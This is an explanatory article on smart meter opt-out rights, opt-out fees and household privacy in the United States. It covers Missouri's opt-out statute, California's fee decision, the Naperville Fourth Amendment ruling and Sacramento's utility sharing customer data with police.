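Pennsylvania's courts found no right to refuse a smart meter in Act 129, but Missouri's legislature created one. Since July 2026, Missouri customers have been able to opt out without first proving a medical reason, and the statute limits what the utility can charge them for doing so.

Under Missouri's statute, a utility also can't satisfy a customer who opts out by disabling a smart meter's transmitter and leaving the device on the wall, a gap that weakens many opt-outs. The customer is entitled to a "traditional meter", and the statute's definition excludes a smart meter with some of its functions switched off. Colorado's definition of the same term is less clear on this point. Missouri customers may still receive a digital meter rather than a mechanical one, because the exclusion doesn't cover digital meters built without those functions.

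A 2023 ruling in Maine accepted smart meters with disabled transmitters as an adequate substitute for analog meters and let a utility make the replacement. Central Maine Power customers who opt out may still keep a working mechanical meter.

Maine's solution works for a customer who objects only to the radio signal, provided that the transmitter really is off. For most other objections, the two states' rules lead to different results. A smart meter with no working transmitter may still record interval data, and the household has to trust the company's assurance about what the device stores, which it would not have to do with an analog meter.

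A utility can also restore a disabled function more easily than it can add a missing one. If it wanted to end its opt-out program, it could reactivate the transmitters already on customers' walls, perhaps without a new installation that would alert them. If it had installed simpler meters, it would have to replace each one, and customers would have a chance to object.

Utilities have a reasonable case for Maine's approach. A company that keeps analog meters must stock and test a second kind of equipment for a small number of people. Pennsylvania's commission made this point in *Povacz*, saying that legislators had not intended companies to maintain two sets of meters to suit customers' preferences. With a single model, the company can switch the transmitter on when a new tenant moves in. But the company gets these savings by installing the device the customer refused.

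### How the answer varies between states

The same corporate group can offer a choice in one state and none in the next. Met-Ed, in Pennsylvania, belongs to FirstEnergy. *Don't want to switch to a smart meter?* (Buduson, 2026), published the day Hendin lost her appeal, reported that FirstEnergy customers in neighboring Ohio can opt out for a monthly fee. FirstEnergy can evidently serve homes without smart meters, so the difference lies more in the states' rules than in the technology.

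Kentucky's regulator handles smart meter refusals case by case. In Massachusetts, only some customers may opt out, and those who do still lose their old meter. Eversource was still extending its rollout there in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Eversource rolls out smart meters to give customers control over power usage* (2026). In Iowa, Alliant does not let homes with solar panels opt out. This is one of the few limits tied to the meter's function, since a home that sends power back to the grid needs a meter that can measure it.

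| State | May a household refuse the device? | What it has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | No, if a large utility serves it | A smart meter, perhaps in another place |
| Missouri | Yes, since July 2026 | A traditional meter, not a smart meter with functions switched off |
| Maine | Not always | In some cases a smart meter with its transmitter disabled |
| New Hampshire | Yes; as of 2019, the utility needed the owner's written consent | The existing meter, unless the owner agrees |
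| Colorado | Yes, with the largest investor-owned utilities | A meter that does not communicate and that the utility reads by hand |
| Massachusetts | Some residential customers may | A non-communicating meter; the utility removes the old one |
| Iowa | Yes with Alliant, except for homes with solar panels | The existing analog meter |
| South Dakota | Only if the utility allows it | Whatever the utility offers |
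| Kentucky | It depends on the case | It depends on the case |

A "yes" in the table means only that the applicable rules let the household refuse the device. The household may still be unable to afford to refuse.

### Which objections succeed

A statutory right is the strongest basis for refusing a smart meter, because the customer doesn't have to justify the decision. A Missouri household can opt out because of privacy or health concerns, or simply because it dislikes the device.

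Where customers have no right to opt out, they cannot refuse a smart meter simply because they don't want one. Pennsylvania's commission told Povacz that, without proof of harm, her request was "essentially the same as any other opt out request based on customer preference". This may help explain why so many of the Pennsylvania cases are about health. A customer who mainly wants privacy or control has little to gain from saying so, while a medical complaint at least leads to a hearing, so the published cases are a poor guide to why people dislike smart meters.

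Unproven health fears also fail as grounds for refusal, even with a doctor's support. In May 2026 the Commonwealth Court rejected the Quigleys' case against PECO because they had submitted scientific articles without an expert to back them. Fears about fire also need proof. According to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, the court held in Kline's case that he had to show that the meters were a fire hazard.

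Customers have a better chance when they challenge where or how the company installs a meter. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court gave two hypothetical examples of a safe but unreasonable installation, a meter so large that it filled the basement and a meter on the front door. In *Branagh*, the commission found PECO's service unreasonable because the company had mishandled its notices and the installation of a gas smart meter. A customer who wins on these grounds probably still gets a smart meter, because any accommodation must comply with Act 129 and the utility's tariff.

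A utility may also agree to a compromise that no court would order. PECO once put a customer's smart meter on a pole away from the house, and its tariff lets customers choose where the meter goes. Moving the meter can satisfy someone who worries about radio signals, if the property and budget allow it, but it doesn't help someone who objects to having their electricity use recorded, because the meter still collects the same data.

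Keeping the installer out is riskier than any of these. In May 2026 the Commonwealth Court ruled that PECO had the authority to cut off electricity to a customer named Norman, who had not let the company replace his meter.

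## What does refusing cost, and who should pay?

Most households that are allowed to refuse a smart meter have to pay to do so, and the fees vary widely. Over five years, refusing costs $435 with Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) in California and up to $2,082 with Eversource in Massachusetts. Green Mountain Power in Vermont has so far charged nothing.

Regulators usually justify fees for refusing a smart meter by cost causation, the rate-setting principle that whoever causes a cost should pay it. If the utility spread the cost of manual meter readings across all customers, those with smart meters would pay for a service they don't use.

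To apply the principle, a regulator has to decide which costs a refusal causes. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) spent nearly three years on this question.

### Which costs does a refusal cause?

Commissioner Michael Peevey used a "but for" test in the draft decision he put before the CPUC in December 2014. An expense counted as a cost of the opt-out program only if the utility would not have had it without the opt-out option.

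Under this test, the utilities could not recover everything they had claimed. PG&E had claimed for repeated trips to homes where its installers had been unable to fit a smart meter. It was already making such trips before anyone could opt out, so Peevey cut $7.36 million from its metering costs. He also found it implausible that PG&E needed about two handheld devices for every meter reader, and let it recover the cost of only 200. San Diego Gas & Electric lost a claim of $27,934 for analog meters because the commission had already let it recover the cost of its old ones.

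The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, wanted a stricter test. It argued that PG&E's existing rates already covered customer support, so a call about opting out did not automatically justify additional funding. Peevey rejected this because it would reopen selected parts of an earlier settlement on PG&E's rates.

Costs also depend on how a utility staffs its meter reading. Southern California Gas proposed a meter-reading fee almost four times PG&E's. The state's ratepayer advocates traced part of the difference to the company's plan to use energy technicians as well as lower-paid meter readers.

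The "but for" test treats the smart meter as the norm, which is debatable. A household that has had the same mechanical meter for thirty years has not asked for anything new, and someone used to read it in person at no extra charge. One could equally say that the utility caused the cost when it stopped reading everyone else's meter by hand. Another consumer group, the Aglet Consumer Alliance, argued similarly that it would be "unfair to assign very high opt out charges" to people who had never wanted smart meters.

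California's utilities recover the cost of installing smart meters from a broad set of customers, so people who refuse the meters also help pay for them. Peevey agreed with Aglet that sharing opt-out costs broadly would be consistent with that practice.

### How California settled on $75 and $10

PG&E originally proposed an upfront charge of about $270, according to ABC7 News, and a first draft decision in late 2011 reduced it to $90 plus $15 a month. In February 2012 the CPUC set interim fees of $75 upfront and $10 a month, or $10 upfront and $5 a month for low-income customers. It then held hearings on the permanent fees.

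PG&E was willing to keep the interim fees and collect the shortfall from all its distribution customers. The other three large utilities wanted refusers to cover the whole cost. Southern California Gas asked for $126 at the start, or $179 if it had already installed its equipment, and $24 a month. Aglet suggested $30 at the start and $3 a month. It pointed out that a typical household spent around $100 a month on energy, so the gas company's monthly fee alone would have added about a quarter to that bill.

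The commissioners had two drafts to choose from, both of which kept the interim fees. *Decision Regarding SmartMeter Opt-Out Provisions*, by the judge in the case, Yip-Kikugawa (2014), set no end date for the monthly charge. According to agenda slides from the CPUC (2014), Peevey's alternate ended the charge after three years and let the utilities recover any shortfall from all residential customers. The commission voted unanimously for fees with the three-year limit, according to CalCoastNews' *California restricts fees on smart meter opt-outs* (2014). PG&E's *Electric Schedule E-SOP* (2015), which implements the final decision (14-12-078), also includes the limit.

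Peevey defended the three-year limit by saying he expected the utilities to have absorbed manual readings into their normal operations by then, which might make the extra expense difficult to separate. This isn't very convincing, because someone still has to visit the house to read the meter in the fourth year. He had a better argument for capping the fees at all. Cost causation was a useful principle, he wrote, but the commission also had to consider factors such as fairness and ability to pay, and fees should not "unreasonably deter" people from opting out.

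He wrote that the evidence did not justify making "non-participants" bear any of the cost, yet he assigned the shortfall to all residential customers, most of whom have smart meters. He may have meant "non-participants" to cover only businesses, which cannot use the opt-out and whose representatives had objected to paying for it.

Aglet proposed that shareholders pay 10% of the program's costs, since a utility that can pass on whatever it spends has little reason to economize. Peevey instead capped the costs that each utility could recover, at $35.3 million for PG&E. He also reduced the work by having meters read every other month, with an estimated bill in between.

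### Can a utility charge people who refuse for medical reasons?

Some opponents of the fees said that radio signals made them ill. They saw the fees as a surcharge on disability, which the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) restricts. Kasnitz (2012) made this case to the commission for the Center for Accessible Technology in *Revised Opening Brief on Legal Issues*. A group of counties and towns added that a rule that appears neutral can still harm disabled people in particular.

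Both drafts rejected the claim. Peevey accepted that one part of the ADA binds the commission as a public body, but he found that the part covering businesses open to the public does not apply to a meter service that the utility provides only at people's homes. He wrote that no court or agency had recognized sensitivity to radio signals as a disability, and that everyone who refuses pays the same fee whatever the reason. California's ban on charging people differently because of a medical condition did not support the claim either, since the fee depends only on which meter the customer has. He left open the possibility of reconsidering if a court or agency recognized the condition.

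Customers in California can refuse for any reason or none, and don't have to prove an illness as customers in Pennsylvania do. But because anyone may refuse, the commission could treat the fee as a charge for a preference, even for people who believe they have no choice.

### Why fewer refusers can mean a higher fee

Some of a utility's opt-out costs stay the same however many people refuse. It has to change its billing software for 500 refusers much as it would for 50,000. Other costs, such as fitting a meter, arise for each household. If F is the fixed cost, v the cost per refuser and N the number of refusers, a fee that covers everything is:

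fee = F/N + v

PG&E's filings suggest plausible numbers. According to Yip-Kikugawa, it put its information technology costs for the program at about $10.4 million over 2012 and 2013, most of which probably would not shrink much if fewer people refused. A 2012 estimate in Greentech Media's *California rules on analog opt outs finalizes smart grid metrics* put the cost of going back to an analog meter at $416, only $14 more than switching off a smart meter's radio. With F at a round $10 million and v at $416, the fee looks like this:

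| Number of refusers | Share of the fixed cost | Cost per refuser | Fee that covers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148,500 | $67 | $416 | $483 |
| 54,000 | $185 | $416 | $601 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $416 | $1,416 |

The first two rows use PG&E's own forecasts. It originally expected 148,500 customers to refuse, and later about 54,000 by 2014.

A fee that covers the full cost of refusing can also keep rising as people stop refusing. Suppose a tenth of the 54,000 refusers give up because of the $601 charge. The other 48,600 then have to pay $622 each, and some of them may give up as well. The cost per refuser might also rise because a meter reader who once walked down a street now has to drive between scattered houses.

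California's cap breaks this loop. If 54,000 customers each pay $435, the utility collects $23.5 million toward a cost of $32.5 million, leaving $9 million uncovered. If, say, 5 million residential customers shared that shortfall, each would pay $1.80 once. These numbers support Peevey's expectation that the effect on other customers' bills would be "nominal".

PG&E's revenue request fell much further than the formula would predict. It first asked to collect $113.4 million for 2012 and 2013, and later asked for $16.0 million. Both drafts attributed the drop largely to fewer expected refusers. But the expected number of refusers fell by 64% and the request fell by 86%, so the amount per expected refuser dropped from about $764 to $297, when under the formula it should have risen. PG&E must have changed something besides the number of refusers it expected.

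The smaller request also understates the program's cost. PG&E still put its total spending over the two years at $43.1 million, or about $800 for each expected refuser. A two-year request covers only part of that spending because utilities recover the price of equipment over many years.

In response, the commission sensibly required the utilities to track what they actually spent and collected, so that an inflated forecast would not lead to excessive charges.

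### Five years of fees compared

The totals below are for a household that refuses for five years, stays at the same address and has one meter.

| Utility or rule | One-time fee | Monthly fee | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Mountain Power, Vermont | None | None | $0 |
| PG&E, California, low-income | $10 | $5 for 36 months | $190 |
| Alliant Energy, Iowa | None | $4.06 | $244 |
| PG&E, California | $75 | $10 for 36 months | $435 |
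| Ameren Missouri | $100 | $15 | $1,000 |
| Missouri's legal maximum | $125 | $15 | $1,025 |
| FirstEnergy, Ohio | None, or $41.72 to exchange the meter | $28.29 | $1,697 or $1,739 |
| BC Hydro, British Columbia | None | 32.40 Canadian dollars | 1,944 Canadian dollars |
| Eversource, Massachusetts | Up to $42 | $34 | Up to $2,082 |

The fees differ partly because some utilities read the meter more often than others. PG&E reads it six times a year, so a customer pays $20 per visit while the monthly charge lasts. Alliant reads it twice a year, for about $24 per visit. If Eversource reads it every month, as its fee implies, it charges $34 per visit. These prices are much closer together than the total fees, and a utility could start lowering its fee by reading the meter less often.

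Missouri's legislature set the caps itself. Its statute, reproduced by CounselStack, lets utilities charge up to $125 to replace a smart meter and up to $15 a month for using a traditional one. Two of the state's utilities charge at or near the maximum. Ameren Missouri's *Understanding Your Meter Service* (2026) lists fees of $100 and $15, and Liberty Utilities' *Smart Meter Opt Out Form* (2026) lists $125 and $15. A cap protects customers from a fee like Eversource's, but it also gives companies an obvious amount to charge.

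Missouri customers may read their own meters, and the utility then needs to visit only once a year to check. That saves it eleven of twelve monthly trips, so a fee based on cost causation would presumably be much lower. The state's final rule, published in the Missouri Register's *Orders of Rulemaking* (2026), lets a utility set a separate fee for these customers but doesn't require one. Ameren Missouri still charges them the monthly fee, which comes to $180 a year for one visit.

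FirstEnergy customers in Ohio can avoid the $41.72 exchange charge by keeping the smart meter with its transmitter disabled, but they still pay $28.29 a month, according to the company's *Residential Opt-Out*. Buduson reported that the company confirmed the monthly figure in January 2026.

A household may also owe more than one fee. Liberty Utilities charges for each meter. Summit Natural Gas of Missouri's *Advanced Meter Opt-Out Program* sets the same fees of $125 once and $15 a month, so a home that pays the maximum for both gas and electricity would owe $2,050 over five years. PG&E charges only once for both services, but many households in southern California buy electricity and gas from different companies and owe $870 if they refuse both companies' smart meters.

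People who move also pay more. According to PG&E's *SmartMeter™ opt-out program*, the charges start again at a new address. A customer who moves after three years and opts out again pays another $75 and then $10 a month, for a five-year total of $750 instead of $435. The three-year limit therefore helps homeowners more than renters, who tend to move more often.

### Does the price put people off?

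Refusing a smart meter is free in Vermont, where about 8,000 of Green Mountain Power's 275,000 customers, or just under 3%, have done so. In California, where customers have to pay to refuse, under 1% had done so early on.

If the fee explained the whole difference, it would deter about two out of three people who would refuse for free. But the two states differ in other ways. California's figure is from the first years of its program, and Vermont's customers have had longer to decide. Local campaigns, the wording of the letters and the ease of the form could each change a rate this small. Vermont may also have made refusal free because opposition there was already strong.

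Price does not fully explain the change in PG&E's forecasts of how many customers would refuse. The company expected 148,500 refusers when it was proposing an upfront charge of about $270. After the commission set the charge at $75, the forecast fell to 54,000. A lower charge should have led more people to refuse, so PG&E had evidently misjudged initially how many customers minded the meters.

A better test would follow one utility's customers before and after a change in the fee, while the meter and the letters stayed the same. Vermont may provide such a test, because in 2026 its legislature was considering a bill, S.213, that would allow utilities to charge for refusing. If utilities there started charging, the number of the 8,000 who then accepted a smart meter would be better evidence of deterrence than any comparison between states. That count would still miss people who never considered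 refusing because they had heard it was expensive.

Fees are most likely to deter people with little money to spare, but overall opt-out rates don't show who was deterred. Two utilities could both have a rate of 1%, even if one's refusers came from every income group and the other's were nearly all well off. A regulator would need to know how many low-income customers refuse to tell the two apart. California's discount for these customers makes that fairly easy to count, since PG&E bills those who refuse at a different rate.

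### Costs that are not on the list of fees

A household that refuses a smart meter may lose cheaper electricity. FirstEnergy's customers in Ohio have to leave any rate that varies by time of day before they opt out. For someone with an electric car, losing that rate could cost more than the opt-out fee. Suppose the car uses 300 kilowatt-hours a month and electricity costs 10 cents less per kilowatt-hour at night. Without the night rate, the driver pays $30 more a month, or $1,800 over five years, slightly more than FirstEnergy's fees.

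A utility can let customers who refuse smart meters keep some discounts. Under PG&E's tariff, they can't join the SmartRate plan, but they can still get the discount from ordinary time-of-use rates if they accept a digital meter that doesn't communicate instead of an analog one.

A rate that rewards people for moving their energy use to the night needs a meter that records the time, so there is a technical reason to require a smart meter for it. Tying an unrelated benefit to the meter is harder to defend. In Britain, plans for business energy contracts from 2027 would make a smart meter a condition of some deals, leaving businesses that refused one with fewer contracts to choose from. This kind of penalty doesn't appear on a bill as an opt-out fee, so a regulator that caps the fee may not notice it.

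Some customers pay the fee without choosing to refuse. PG&E normally treats silence as consent and installs a smart meter. But if its installer can't reach the meter, and the customer has received notice of the opt-out and not replied, PG&E's tariff treats the customer as having opted out, and the charges begin. Edward Hasbrouck challenged the tariff, but the CPUC denied his request for a rehearing in its *Order Modifying Resolution E-4533 and Denying Rehearing of Resolution, as Modified* (2014). Utilities in Maryland have also charged customers who never answered.

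Without the rule, anyone could get free manual readings by locking the gate and ignoring the letters, while customers who filled in the form had to pay. But the rule also applies to people who never objected to anything and were in the hospital or couldn't read the letter. Those who are poor pay the full $75 and $10 unless they have enrolled in a discount program.

### Should refusers pay, or everyone?

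The argument for charging people who refuse is that it is fairer to other customers. If refusing is free, a struggling family that accepted its smart meter helps pay for a meter reader to visit a wealthy neighbor, who may have refused for a reason the family finds silly. A fee makes people weigh what their preference costs, and most utilities would probably add that a free opt-out reduces the savings that justified buying the smart meters.

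But a flat fee is hardest on the households that can least afford it. The family in Greenfield would pay Eversource $408 a year to refuse, the same as a household with ten times its income, and it can't switch to a utility that charges less.

The size of the sums seems to me to favor sharing most of the cost, at least while few people refuse.

If manual readings cost $10 a month per household, serving Green Mountain Power's 8,000 refusers would cost $960,000 a year, or about $3.50 for each of its 275,000 customers. At Eversource's price of $34 a month, it would be about $12 per customer. Either amount would be a small burden on a struggling family with a smart meter, but charging refusers the full $408 a year could determine whether a struggling family can refuse at all.

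This argument would stop working if many more customers refused. If 30% did, covering a cost of $10 a month for each of them would take $36 a year from every customer, and the utility would be running two large metering systems side by side. A regulator could reasonably start with a low fee or none and revisit it if more customers refused.

Under California's compromise, people who refuse pay part of the cost, and customers share the rest. People on low incomes pay less, but only if they are enrolled in an assistance program, so a family just above the income limit, or one that never applied, pays the full $435. Missouri's statute caps the fees but has no lower cap for poor households.

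## Does privacy law protect people who cannot refuse?

Households that are not allowed to refuse a smart meter, or cannot afford to, have to rely on rules about what happens to their readings. In the United States, those rules limit police access to the readings more than they limit a utility's ability to collect and analyze them.

The best-known American ruling on the subject concerns Naperville, Illinois, a city that owns its electric utility. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court agreed with residents that recording their electricity use every 15 minutes was a search of their homes, but allowed the city to keep doing it.

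### What Naperville's residents objected to

Naperville won $11 million from a federal program to modernize its grid and began replacing analog meters with smart meters. Residents had to buy their electricity from the city and could not opt out. The new meters recorded electricity use every 15 minutes, and the city kept the readings for up to three years, or about 105,000 readings per home.

Residents could ask for a "non-wireless" meter, but this was a smart meter with its wireless transmission disabled. The court noted that it collected equally rich data, which someone had to retrieve by hand, so it did not help residents who objected to having their habits recorded.

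A group called Naperville Smart Meter Awareness sued, saying the readings showed when people were home, when they slept and ate, and which appliances they used. Records of electric car charging could also reveal their travel routines. The group relied on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, and on a similar clause in the Illinois constitution.

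The case never went to trial. The district court dismissed two versions of the complaint and refused to accept a third because it found that even that version did not describe a plausible violation. The appeal judges therefore had to assume that the group's allegations were true and decide whether the alleged conduct would amount to an unreasonable search.

Nobody had tested what Naperville's meters revealed. The law professor Orin Kerr criticized the court for treating the complaint's account of academic studies as fact. In *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* (2018), he also found it odd that the judges did not stress how early in the case they were ruling.

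Later research supports the residents' claims about when people are home and when they charge their cars better than those about most other appliances.

### Why recording electricity use was a search

The court relied mainly on *Kyllo v. United States*, a 2001 Supreme Court case. Police had pointed a thermal imager at a house, found that the garage roof and one wall were unusually hot, and concluded that the occupant was growing marijuana under halide lamps. The Supreme Court called the scan a search, even though the device showed no people and could not see through walls. Under *Kyllo*, the government searches a home when it uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details that it once could have learned only by entering.

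The Seventh Circuit found the meter readings at least as revealing as those thermal images. Someone has to infer from the readings that a person is asleep or in the shower, but under *Kyllo*, learning something by inference can still be a search. The judges added that police could compare a home's readings with the pattern of grow lights and be more confident than the officers in *Kyllo* that the home had them. They could also do this for many homes, going back years, with little effort.

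Kerr thought the comparison overlooked an important difference. The police in *Kyllo* brought a new device to someone's house without the occupant's knowledge, whereas Naperville's utility was recording how much of its own electricity it delivered. The law has traditionally let people keep a record of their own side of a transaction. As Kerr read the opinion, the city conducted a search by saving the information at short intervals, because it could then learn things about its customers that it could not learn before.

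*Kyllo*'s exception for devices "in general public use" is another weak point. The Seventh Circuit ruled that smart meters were "not yet so pervasive" that they met this description, but they are common now. Kerr pointed out the strange result that the city would have to be careful while it introduced the meters but could do as it liked once they were common.

The exception may be narrower than Kerr feared. The court described it as covering technology that the general public routinely uses, such as an ordinary aircraft flown over someone's backyard. Residents cannot read their neighbors' meters even if every house has a smart meter, so on this reading smart meters remain a tool of the electricity industry, however many it installs. But the phrase "not yet so pervasive" suggests that the number installed could matter, so a city could still argue that the protection has lapsed.

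### Why buying electricity was not consent

Naperville also argued that its residents had given up their privacy by choosing to buy electricity. It relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people who voluntarily share information with someone else can no longer expect it to stay private, so the government may obtain it from that party without a warrant.

The court first answered that there was no third party, because the city itself collected the data. Kerr called this "a bit backwards", because people who tell something directly to a government agent usually have no more protection than people who tell it to a company. *Too Smart by Half?*, a commentary on the regulation blog Notice & Comment, makes the same objection.

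The second answer is more useful to customers of an essential service. Less than two months earlier, in *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court had ruled that people do not voluntarily hand over a record of their movements just by using a cell phone. The Seventh Circuit applied the same reasoning to electricity, concluding that people do not accept near-constant monitoring just by using it. The court wrote that "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all". However, the judges had already said that no third party was involved, and they added only that they doubted the older precedents extended this far.

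A newer Supreme Court decision, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), strengthens that second answer. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had obtained data from Google about phones near the scene. A lower court panel had found that this was not a search, because the suspect had "voluntarily exposed" two hours of location records to the company. The Supreme Court disagreed in June 2026, six to three. The third-party doctrine does not cover such records, according to SC Media's *Supreme Court limits geofence search warrants, bolsters privacy rights* (2026).

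*Chatrie* concerned phones, and a court could decide that a record of someone's electricity use reveals less than a record of where they went. But a household with a compulsory meter seems to have a stronger argument than a phone user that it did not consent to being recorded, because leaving a phone at home for an afternoon is much easier than turning off the refrigerator.

### Why the city could keep recording

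The Fourth Amendment prohibits only unreasonable searches. Naperville was not investigating crimes, so the court weighed the intrusion on residents against the city's reasons for collecting the data. The court presumed that searching a home without a warrant is unreasonable, but found that the city had overcome that presumption.

The Seventh Circuit thought the intrusion was small because utility staff, not police, collected and reviewed the readings, and nobody entered the home. It compared the case with *Camara v. Municipal Court*, in which the Supreme Court had required a warrant for housing inspections. A housing inspector enters the home and may find violations that lead to prosecution, whereas the Seventh Circuit noted that using too much electricity was not yet a crime in Naperville. The city had also promised in its Smart Grid Customer Bill of Rights not to give customer data to the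 police without a warrant or court order.

On the other side, the court listed several benefits of smart meters. Utilities can restore power faster after an outage, charge different prices at different times and make fewer visits to people's homes.

This balancing is weak because the court counted the benefits of smart meters in general, while the residents were challenging the detailed record. A utility needs only one remote reading a month to avoid sending someone to read the meter, and Alliant's free "opt-out mode" in Iowa transmits only that. To charge by time of day, a utility needs only a total for each price period. Neither purpose obviously requires 105,000 readings from each home. A city might have good reasons to keep them, such as planning where to reinforce the grid, but the court did not ask whether less data would have been enough.

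In *The Fourth Amendment in Your Shower*, Franklin (2021) reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. She argued that the court gave too little weight to the home, which has the strongest protection in Fourth Amendment law, and to the length of time the data covered. A single reading reveals almost nothing, but years of readings can show a pattern that no ordinary search would uncover. Franklin proposed that government bodies, including city-owned utilities, should need a warrant or consent to collect detailed data about an individual home. She thought utilities had other ways to keep the grid reliable.

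The Seventh Circuit said its conclusion could change if a city collected readings at shorter intervals, or if police or other officials outside the utility could get the data more easily. The court also told Naperville that the city could have avoided the dispute by giving residents "a genuine opportunity to consent" to the meters. This advice was not binding, so it gave residents no right to refuse.

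### What better software does to the court's reasoning

No court appears to have decided what should happen when the readings stay the same but the software that analyzes them improves, so the discussion below is analysis rather than settled law.

The length of the interval is a rough measure of how much someone can learn about a home. Earlier in the opinion, the judges wrote that the accuracy of predictions also depends on "the sophistication of the tools used to analyze that data", but they did not include better tools among the changes that might alter the result.

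Suppose that in 2018 software needed readings every five minutes to work out when a family cooked dinner, and that a later program needs them only every 15 minutes. The family has lost as much privacy as if the city had shortened the interval to five minutes, a change the court said could alter its conclusion. Yet the meter is the same, and no one has notified the family. Because Naperville keeps readings for up to three years, the city could also run the new program on readings taken before the program existed.

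A 15-minute average erases some information, as with the three-minute kettle, and better software cannot recover it. A program may still guess correctly from the time of day and the family's habits.

Better software for analyzing the readings would strengthen the finding that the city had conducted a search, a point the residents had already won, because that finding depended on what someone could learn from the readings. But the judges decided whether the search was reasonable mostly by considering what the utility did with the readings, so software that nobody used would have little effect on that question.

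The result becomes less certain if the utility runs the program on every home, because the court would find it harder to call the search "minimally invasive". The city would reply that the analysis also helps it predict demand or prevent outages, which would strengthen its case. Residents would probably have the strongest case against inferences that have little to do with supplying electricity, such as how many people live in a house and whether any of them work.

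### Most utilities are not bound by the Fourth Amendment

The family in Greenfield could not bring a Fourth Amendment claim like the one in the Naperville case, because the amendment restrains the government and Eversource is a private company. Private companies also supply most of the country's electricity. As Notice & Comment explains, the Supreme Court ruled in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974) that heavy regulation does not by itself make a private utility part of the government.

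A private utility may therefore record and analyze its customers' electricity use without having to show that this is reasonable under the Constitution. The Constitution still binds the police when they ask the utility for the records. In *Chatrie*, the search took place when officers acquired data from Google, which is also a private company. If courts extend that reasoning to electricity, police would generally need a warrant to get a household's interval data from Eversource. *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026) points out that the decision does not ban police access altogether.

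Before *Naperville*, courts had held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover monthly readings from analog meters, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported the Naperville residents. A household that keeps its analog meter reveals much less than one with a smart meter, but the police may be able to get its readings without a warrant.

In some states, laws and regulators fill part of the gap by setting rules for how utilities handle customer data. Notice & Comment gives the impression, which it says is not based on in-depth study, that these rules concern fair handling of the data. They do not seem to limit how often a meter transmits or how long the utility keeps the readings. A company could follow such rules and still build a detailed profile of every customer.

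### How Sacramento's utility helped the police

Police in Sacramento, California, already had much the same easy access that the Seventh Circuit warned about. The publicly owned Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) gave them the names, addresses and electricity consumption of customers who used a lot of power. The police were looking for homes where people grew cannabis.

Police asked SMUD several times a year to search its records of 650,000 customers, according to EFF, which represented the people who sued. The utility looked for high monthly use and for certain patterns in hourly readings. It gave police more than 33,000 tips over more than a decade, about one for every 20 customers, though the same home could have appeared more than once.

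Alfonso Nguyen, one of the plaintiffs, lives with his elderly mother and says nobody in his home has ever grown marijuana. In his account, published in EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, sheriff's deputies came to the house twice. On the first visit, one pushed his wheelchair aside and searched the home without a warrant. On the second, deputies told him SMUD had reported high electricity use, and one put a hand on his gun. Nguyen contacted the utility, which admitted disclosing his data.

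The lawsuit also alleged discrimination. EFF says that the city imposed nearly $100 million in fines in two years and that more than 85% of them, by value or number, fell on owners of Asian descent. It also says that a SMUD analyst avoided searching a mostly white neighborhood, and that a police official removed non-Asian names from one list. The court did not rule on these allegations in its judgment.

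Such a search can send police to innocent people. Suppose that one home in 1,000 grows cannabis illegally, and that the utility's method flags 90% of those homes and 2% of the others. Among 650,000 customers, it would correctly flag 585 homes and wrongly flag 12,987, so about 96% of the tips would be wrong. These rates are invented because the true ones are unknown.

Better software would reduce the number of false tips about innocent customers, to about 650 if it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of homes. But the utility would reach that accuracy by examining everyone's electricity use more closely.

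### What the Sacramento court stopped

California law requires utilities such as SMUD to keep customers' electricity data confidential, with narrow exceptions. SMUD relied on the exception for ongoing investigations, but in November 2025 Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled that regular requests for whole zip codes, made without any report of a crime, were not an investigation. The police had made these requests on a form that SMUD had drafted, with the claim of an "ongoing investigation" already printed on it.

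The ruling became a judgment on January 8, 2026. In the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), Nguyen and another resident, Khurshid Khoja, won against SMUD under the confidentiality statute. They lost their claim that the searches violated the state constitution, and they lost both claims against the city and its police chief. The court also found that the Asian American Liberation Network, a community group, had no standing to sue.

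The Sacramento County Superior Court's accompanying order, *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), is narrower than EFF's description of a defeated surveillance program might suggest. It bars SMUD from using the exception for investigations to give police customer information by zip code when no investigation is under way, and it gave SMUD 60 days to report what it had done to comply. The order does not limit how SMUD analyzes hourly readings for its own purposes, and police can presumably still ask for a particular suspect's records.

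EFF objects most to the loss on the constitutional claim. In its view, the court missed that SMUD was searching detailed readings at the police's request and passing on what it learned. This seems to describe the problem correctly, however California's constitution should be interpreted. A utility could keep every hourly reading to itself and send the police only a list of homes that "probably have grow lights". A law that protects only the readings would not cover that list, even though it would reveal more about what happens inside those homes than a page of unexplained numbers.

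SMUD had also argued that its customers consented to the searches. The judge did not accept this, according to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), which adds that customers have no practical alternative to SMUD. By this account, the Sacramento ruling is broadly in line with *Naperville*, though EFF had largely won the case and was seeking attorney's fees when it wrote the motion.

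The same motion shows how hard it is for customers to enforce their rights. The lawyers spent more than four years on the case, went through nearly 100,000 pages of documents and questioned seven witnesses under oath. In March 2026 they asked for about $2.1 million in fees. Customers also cannot object until they learn that the utility has shared their data, and Nguyen found out only because deputies came to his door.

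Refusing a smart meter would have given a Sacramento customer partial protection at best. SMUD customers who opt out can have an analog meter, which produces no hourly readings. But it still produces a monthly total, and a family with an electric heater and a big house could have ended up on a list for high use.

### Consenting to the data instead of the device

The Seventh Circuit suggested that Naperville ask residents for consent to install the meter. Franklin proposes that a city-owned utility instead ask for consent to collect detailed data. Under her proposal, Naperville could have put a smart meter on every house but collected only coarse readings from residents who did not agree to more.

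This division suits a service that people cannot leave. The utility gets standard equipment and remote billing, and the household decides whether anyone may keep a record of its daily life. In France, EDF leaves customers who have not consented out of its appliance analysis, which shows that a large company can treat households differently according to their choice.

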